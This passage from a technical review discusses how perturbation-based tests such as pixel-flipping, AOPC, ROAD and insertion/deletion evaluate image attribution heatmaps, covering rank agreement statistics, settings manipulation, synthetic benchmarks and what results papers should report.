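Sensitivity-n therefore tests the sizes of the values, which matter for methods such as LRP and integrated gradients that are meant to divide the output among the pixels. But adding 1 to every value in the heatmap doesn't change the correlation, because every pair's sum rises by 2. To check the actual amounts, one has to compare the sums with the drops directly. The test also replaces pixels with a fill, so it has the same problem with off-distribution images as pixel-flipping.

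### When either of two regions is enough

Redundant evidence can make an important region look irrelevant. The earlier network gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if the face or the tail is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Occlusion removes one region at a time, so it gives both regions a relevance of zero, although removing both lowers the score by 0.8. Shapley values also count removals in which the other region is already missing, so they give the face and the tail 0.4 each. Redundancy causes the same problem in text. If a review calls a film great, superb and beautiful, as in an example from Zhou and Shah, deleting any one of these words may leave the prediction unchanged.

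Cumulative removal does reveal the redundancy, but only once both regions are gone. Now suppose the picture also has eight background regions that don't affect the score. The AOPC depends on how early the second of the two important regions disappears:

| Heatmap | Average step at which the score falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Marks face and tail | 2 | 0.65 |
| Marks only the face | 6 | 0.36 |
| Marks nothing, as occlusion does | 7.3 | 0.27 |

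The averages apply when regions with equal relevance are removed in random order. Occlusion does no better than a random ranking here, even if it uses the same regions and fill as the test.

A heatmap that marks only the face can be correct. If the network takes the larger of two signals and the face's signal is slightly larger, the face alone produced the output, though the tail would have produced nearly the same output without it. LRP and gradient methods trace the output back through only the larger signal, so they mark the face and not the tail. The test gives them a low score because it measures what must be removed before the prediction fails, and that includes the tail.

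## Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

Most published rankings of heatmap methods compare averages over hundreds or thousands of images. An average over that many images can be very precise and still be a poor guide to any single heatmap.

Suppose method A's AOPC exceeds method B's by 0.01 on average, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.006 to 0.014, so A's lead is almost certainly real. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A scores higher on only 52% of the images.

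Tomsett and colleagues saw this pattern in their CIFAR-10 experiment. The scores of individual images varied widely, but the confidence intervals were so narrow that they barely showed on the plots. Earlier papers had reported only the averages. Some of the variation was systematic. Heatmaps of frogs scored better under MoRF and worse under LeRF than heatmaps of other classes, so the mix of classes in a test set affects the result.

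### Agreement between images

One can treat each image as a judge that ranks the heatmap methods, and then measure how well the judges agree. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement among raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, random rankings give about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value.

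For example, three images rank three methods as follows:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The disagreement between two ranks is their squared difference. For method A, the three pairs of images give 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Method B also averages 0.67 and method C averages 0. The average across the three methods, D_o, is therefore 0.44. D_e is the average squared difference over all 36 pairs of the nine pooled ranks, which is 1.5. Alpha is then 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the third image had reversed the order completely, alpha would be −0.19.

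With thousands of images and no ties, alpha is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. Tomsett and colleagues obtained these values:

| Order and steps | Mean fill | Random colours | Mean fill, no edge filter | Random colours, no edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
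| LeRF, 100 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest alpha was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below about 0.65 as unreliable. Even 0.48 overstates the test's reliability, because the agreement between images came mainly from the edge filter ranking poorly. Among the four real methods, alpha was at most 0.37. Random colours lowered it further under MoRF, possibly because each draw adds noise. Averaging several runs per image would show how much of the disagreement comes from that noise.

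The fill also affected which images scored well. For MoRF after 100 steps, the correlation between images' scores under random colours and under mean fill ranged from 0.57 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. Both runs removed the same pixels in the same order, so only the replacement colours can account for the difference.

Some of the remaining agreement reflects the images rather than the heatmaps. Under MoRF, the scores of different real methods rose and fell together from image to image, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67. SHAP's AOPC under MoRF also had a correlation of 0.77 with its AOPC under LeRF. The paper doesn't mention reversing any signs, so SHAP apparently tended to do well in one test on the same images where it did badly in the other. A likely reason is that some images lose their class easily no matter which pixels are removed.

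An average can be correct even when individual images agree little on the ranking. Someone who must pick one method for a whole dataset can still pick the one with the best average, provided that the network, images and settings match the intended use. But that average is weak evidence of how good the method's heatmap is for one patient's scan. To judge that heatmap, it is better to run the test on that scan, compare the curve with those from many random removal orders on the same scan, and repeat the test with another fill.

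Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and recommend repeating these checks on one's own model and data. Agreement can be much higher in other settings. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class being explained, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on those two. With a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all ImageNet classes. With VGG11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

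High agreement doesn't make a test valid. A test that ranked methods alphabetically would get an alpha of 1, and Fresz and colleagues note that a heatmap marking a single pixel could get a perfect score on their mosaics. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) compared ten metrics on remote-sensing images and found faithfulness metrics less stable than metrics that check how a heatmap responds to small changes or to randomisation. The same caution applies to this result, because those metrics measure different properties.

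### Choosing settings until a method wins

If the settings can change a ranking, an author can search for settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) searched for such settings in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared LRP, gradient sensitivity and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many partly masked inputs. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and ImageNet.

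They varied three settings within the range of common practice, giving 18 combinations: three region sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise and a blur), and whether to normalise the heatmap. The score is the AUC under MoRF, so lower is better.

On MNIST, changing only the fill for removed pixels from uniform noise to a blur moved LRP from last place to first. Its score fell from 25.19 to 19.31 (lower is better), while gradient sensitivity rose from 20.23 to 22.96 and KernelSHAP from 23.94 to 24.87.

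On PneumoniaMNIST, they could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (the usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

LRP's fall from first to last is substantial. The other two methods also swap places, but the differences between them are about 0.4 over 500 images, and the table gives no measure of uncertainty, so the swap could be due to chance.

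The paper also searched for the settings that gave each method its best score, and LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Much of this drop probably comes from how the score is calculated rather than from the heatmaps. The score appears to add up the network's outputs without dividing by the number of steps, so removing twice as many pixels per step roughly halves it. In one comparison on MNIST, the scores of all three methods fell to 48% of their former values, and the ranking stayed the same. Changes in ranking are therefore more important than changes in score.

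As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. They call the result the Mean Resilience Rank. With M methods, the best gets rank 0 and the worst M − 1:

mean rank = average over settings of (rank / M)

For the two MNIST fills above, gradient sensitivity has ranks 0 and 1, LRP has 2 and 0, and KernelSHAP has 1 and 2. Dividing the ranks by 3 and averaging them for each method gives 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. Over all settings and datasets, LRP had the best average, 0.29, just ahead of KernelSHAP at 0.31. Gradient sensitivity averaged 0.41.

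Gradient sensitivity had the worst average rank of the three on ImageNet, even though it came first in all four ImageNet comparisons that the paper prints. It must have done badly under other settings, so the ranking seems easier to manipulate than those four comparisons suggest. The search could miss such settings because it was for large differences in raw scores, and the settings with the largest differences aren't necessarily the ones that change the order.

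Averaging ranks across settings makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it, because someone still has to choose the settings. Every setting gets equal weight, including any fill that damages the images so badly that the order of the methods means little. The ranks depend on which methods are compared, and they don't show how far apart the methods' scores are. Each additional setting also multiplies the number of runs. A simpler protection is to fix the settings before computing any scores and then show how the ranking changes under a few alternatives.

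### Tests with a known answer

Checking that a test gives the right heatmaps the best scores requires knowing in advance which heatmaps are right, so agreement and stability are not enough. Some of the studies described earlier created a known answer by adding noise to heatmaps or planting patterns in the data.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset in which the experimenter can remove evidence cleanly. It contains 50,000 training and 500 test images, all computer-generated, of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a beak, the program redraws the scene without one, which leaves no gap in the image to fill.

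The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so such birds are in-distribution. A bird without a beak may fit several species, and the network learns to treat all of them as correct. With real photographs, fine-tuning can only approximate this match between training and test images.

The experimenters then remove one part at a time and record how far the logit of the bird's species falls. They add up the heatmap's relevance inside each part and compute the rank correlation r between these sums and the drops. The correctness score is

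correctness = 1/2 + r/2, averaged over the test pictures

so a random heatmap gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Hesse and colleagues applied this and several other measures to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. All were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important parts but ranked them poorly by importance. LIME, for example, found the relevant parts as well as integrated gradients did but did not give useful relative values. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks, so even a test with clean removal doesn't give one ranking for all models.

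The "known answer" comes from removing one part at a time, so it misses redundant evidence, as other single-removal tests do. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't necessarily process the parts separately. The invented birds are also much simpler than photographs.

*FunnyBirds* tests heatmaps rather than perturbation scores, so checking a score with it means ranking the heatmaps by that score and comparing the order with the part-based ranking. Domeniconi and colleagues' result on these birds favours ROAD, but only over one weak alternative, Average Drop. Baer and colleagues found much less support for perturbation scores on artificial time series.

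A network may not use a pattern known to be in the data, and it can produce matching outputs for different reasons. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* therefore optimises heatmaps directly for the insertion score, then examines the hidden computation that produces the score.

### Tests that disagree with each other

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared several tests on ImageNet photographs. Their eight heatmap methods included adaSISE, which makes its masks from the network's internal feature maps, and TAME, which trains an additional network to draw the heatmap. The table gives the average scores for a ResNet-50. ROAD is used with the most relevant pixels removed first:

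| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.059 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| LRP | 0.071 | 0.199 | 0.603 |
| Occlusion | 0.088 | 0.238 | 0.501 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.447 | 0.387 |
| adaSISE | 0.129 | 0.166 | 0.635 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.642 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.616 |
| TAME | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.611 |

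Integrated gradients ranks first under deletion but second to last under the other two tests. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between deletion and insertion is −0.62, where a higher rank means a better score in both tests.

They suspected that the heatmaps' sparseness was the cause, so they blurred two of the sparse ones. Blurring SmoothGrad improved its insertion score from 0.387 to 0.565 and its ROAD score from 0.447 to 0.185, but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.101 to 0.109. The scores for integrated gradients changed in the same directions. This fits the earlier evidence that deletion with a flat fill favours scattered pixels, while ROAD favours solid areas.

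The paper also reports correlations over individual images. Different versions of the deletion test, which used mean or random fill and removed pixels or patches, had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with each other. For each heatmap method, deletion and ROAD scores had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.93, but the rank correlation between deletion and ROAD across the eight methods in the table is −0.33.

A simple explanation is that the network's confidence in the intact image affects both scores. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for one image and 0.2 for another, and the curves have the same shape. If the deletion AUC is a fifth of the starting probability, the scores are 0.18 and 0.04. Any other AUC will also be higher for the first image, so the two tests correlate across images even if they disagree about every heatmap.

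The same effect can make the two tests appear to conflict. If the insertion AUC is 70% of the starting value, the scores are 0.63 and 0.14. The first image looks better under insertion and worse under deletion, although the heatmaps are equally good. Vandersmissen and Oramas found correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 between the two tests across images and concluded that the tests define quality in opposite ways. The table is evidence of a conflict, but the correlations across images are only weak evidence. To see whether two tests agree about methods, one should compare how they rank the methods on the same image.

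In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) make this kind of paired comparison. They scored 15 heatmap methods with nine metrics on three image datasets and two networks. For each pair of methods they wanted to compare, they computed the difference in scores on every image and tested whether the average difference was zero, correcting for the number of tests.

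One of the metrics computes the heatmap again for a randomly chosen other class and measures how similar the two maps are. A similarity near 1 means that the heatmap hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain. For a ResNet-50 trained to recognise flowers, some of the results were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
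| Deconvolution | 0.151 | 0.118 | 1.00 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.67 |

Deconvolution and Guided Backprop produced nearly the same map for every class. They ranked below integrated gradients on deletion but above it on insertion. They also did well at localisation on the two datasets with object outlines, with the highest-scoring pixel inside the outline in 78% and 84% of cases. Someone who used only insertion and localisation could have chosen a method whose maps barely depend on the class being explained.

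The main experiment tested variants of integrated gradients in which a generative model determines how the image fades in. Kavak and Wachinger replaced the generated path with a straight line between the same endpoints. With one of the generators, whether the straight line ranked higher depended on the metric. It did better on the class-similarity metric in all six combinations of dataset and network, but worse in all six on monotonicity correlation, another faithfulness metric. On deletion, it did worse in two combinations, with no detectable difference in the other four.

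The researchers' own method, which averages integrated gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the others. This is stronger evidence than one good score, but all five faithfulness metrics replaced removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, so they can share an error. The researchers chose that fill to differ from the black baseline of ordinary integrated gradients. But the noise averages to mid-grey, which is close to the ImageNet mean, so the fill may have favoured the new method. Repeating the test with a different fill would show whether it did.

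Some disagreement is expected because the metrics measure different things, all called faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several definitions that are not equivalent. One compares the sum of the heatmap's values with the difference between the model's scores for the image and for a baseline. Integrated gradients passes that test by construction, however it ranks the pixels.

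### Stability and sensitivity to the class

Maeß and colleagues propose two properties that could explain what makes a heatmap score well on the different metrics. They compute a heatmap for every class, scale each to sum to 1, and use them as the columns of a matrix. The singular values σ_1, σ_2, ... measure how strongly the matrix stretches a vector in different directions, with σ_1 the largest.

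- Stability is 1/σ_1. It is low when large positive and negative values cancel, as they do in noisy heatmaps.
- Sensitivity is √(σ_1² + σ_2² + ...). It is low when the heatmaps for different classes are alike.

Multiplying the two gives a combined score. With two pixels and two classes, for example:

| Heatmaps for the two classes | σ_1, σ_2 | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
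| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 5, 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The second pair of heatmaps does best. The first pair is smooth but doesn't distinguish the classes, and the third distinguishes them but is noisy.

The researchers used this score to tune LRP with the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. A larger γ makes the heatmaps smoother but more alike. The combined score was best at γ = 0.04 on both MNIST and ImageNet. The pixel-flipping score was best at 0.07 on MNIST and 0.3 on ImageNet. The researchers describe the ImageNet heatmaps at 0.3 as stable but low in sensitivity. Pixel-flipping tracks one class at a time, so it does not directly penalise a heatmap that would look the same for another class.

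That doesn't make 0.04 the right setting. Computing the combined score doesn't involve removing any pixels, so the heatmaps (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 1.41 even if the network used the pixels the other way round. The score can help show what pixel-flipping misses, but it can't replace pixel-flipping.

### Testing a test without a known answer

In a small example that opens *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and ranked three heatmap methods with different faithfulness metrics, including pixel-flipping. The plain gradient came first or last depending on the metric.

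Without known answers, they argue, nobody can check whether a metric measures what it should, but one can check whether it behaves sensibly. Their framework, MetaQuantus, makes two kinds of change to the image or to the network's weights:

1. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same. The metric's results should then stay about the same too (noise resilience).
2. A disruptive change, such as randomising the weights, alters the prediction. The metric's results should then change clearly (adversary reactivity).

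Using both checks is more informative than testing stability alone. A metric that returned random numbers would fail the first check, but one that returned the same number for everything would pass it and fail the second.

For AOPC, the second check can be too easy to pass. A network with random weights usually gives every class a low probability, and AOPC can't exceed the intact image's score. AOPC would therefore change even if it couldn't distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one. A metric that passes both checks is worth considering further, but failing either is a reason to drop it or change its settings. Hedström and colleagues intend the framework partly for choosing such settings.

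### What to report

*What Pixels Are Enough?* is a good example of a test described clearly enough for another researcher to follow. It removes pixels from least to most relevant, specifies which mean replaces them, and records the target class's softmax probability at 128 evenly spaced levels up to 90% removal. It includes only correctly classified images and gives the formula for the area. Readers need the formula to interpret the score, because it integrates over percentages, which makes the highest possible score 90 instead of 1.

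A paper should report the results for each fill separately. Averaging over three fills, as *Learn to Rank* does, reduces the influence of any one fill but hides whether the ranking changed between them. Using two fills and both removal orders takes four times as many forward passes as a single test.

Each item in this list would have exposed or prevented a problem described earlier:

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
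|---|---|
| The network's exact weights and training augmentation | Grey patches quickly lowered the score of one ResNet-50, while another still recognised largely grey images. |
| The images tested and the results for each class | On FordA, a good average hid a class for which the test detected almost nothing. |
| The target score | Removing evidence shared by two classes lowered a logit by 5 but left the probability at 0.88. |
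| The size and shape of the regions | Single pixels favour scattered heatmaps, and regions that follow an object can leave its silhouette. |
| The fill, including its exact value | Covering a picture with each superpixel's own mean left "Eskimo dog" at 77%, while black lowered it to 9%. |
| The removal order, and sorting by value or magnitude | Sorting by magnitude instead of value raised the gap for integrated gradients on Food101 from 11.6 to 22.6. |
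| The number of steps, the stopping point and the area formula | In the four-region example, ADCB beat BADC after two steps and lost to it after three. |
| A random order under the same settings | An arbitrary order got an AOPC of 0.38 when the best possible was 0.50. |
| An edge filter under the same settings | Under LeRF, the edge filter ranked above SHAP without using the network. |
| The spread over images and the paired differences between methods | Tomsett and colleagues' images agreed poorly on the ranking, although the averages were precise. |
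| Rankings under at least two fills and both orders | Integrated gradients came first in two of Blücher and colleagues' setups and last in two others. |
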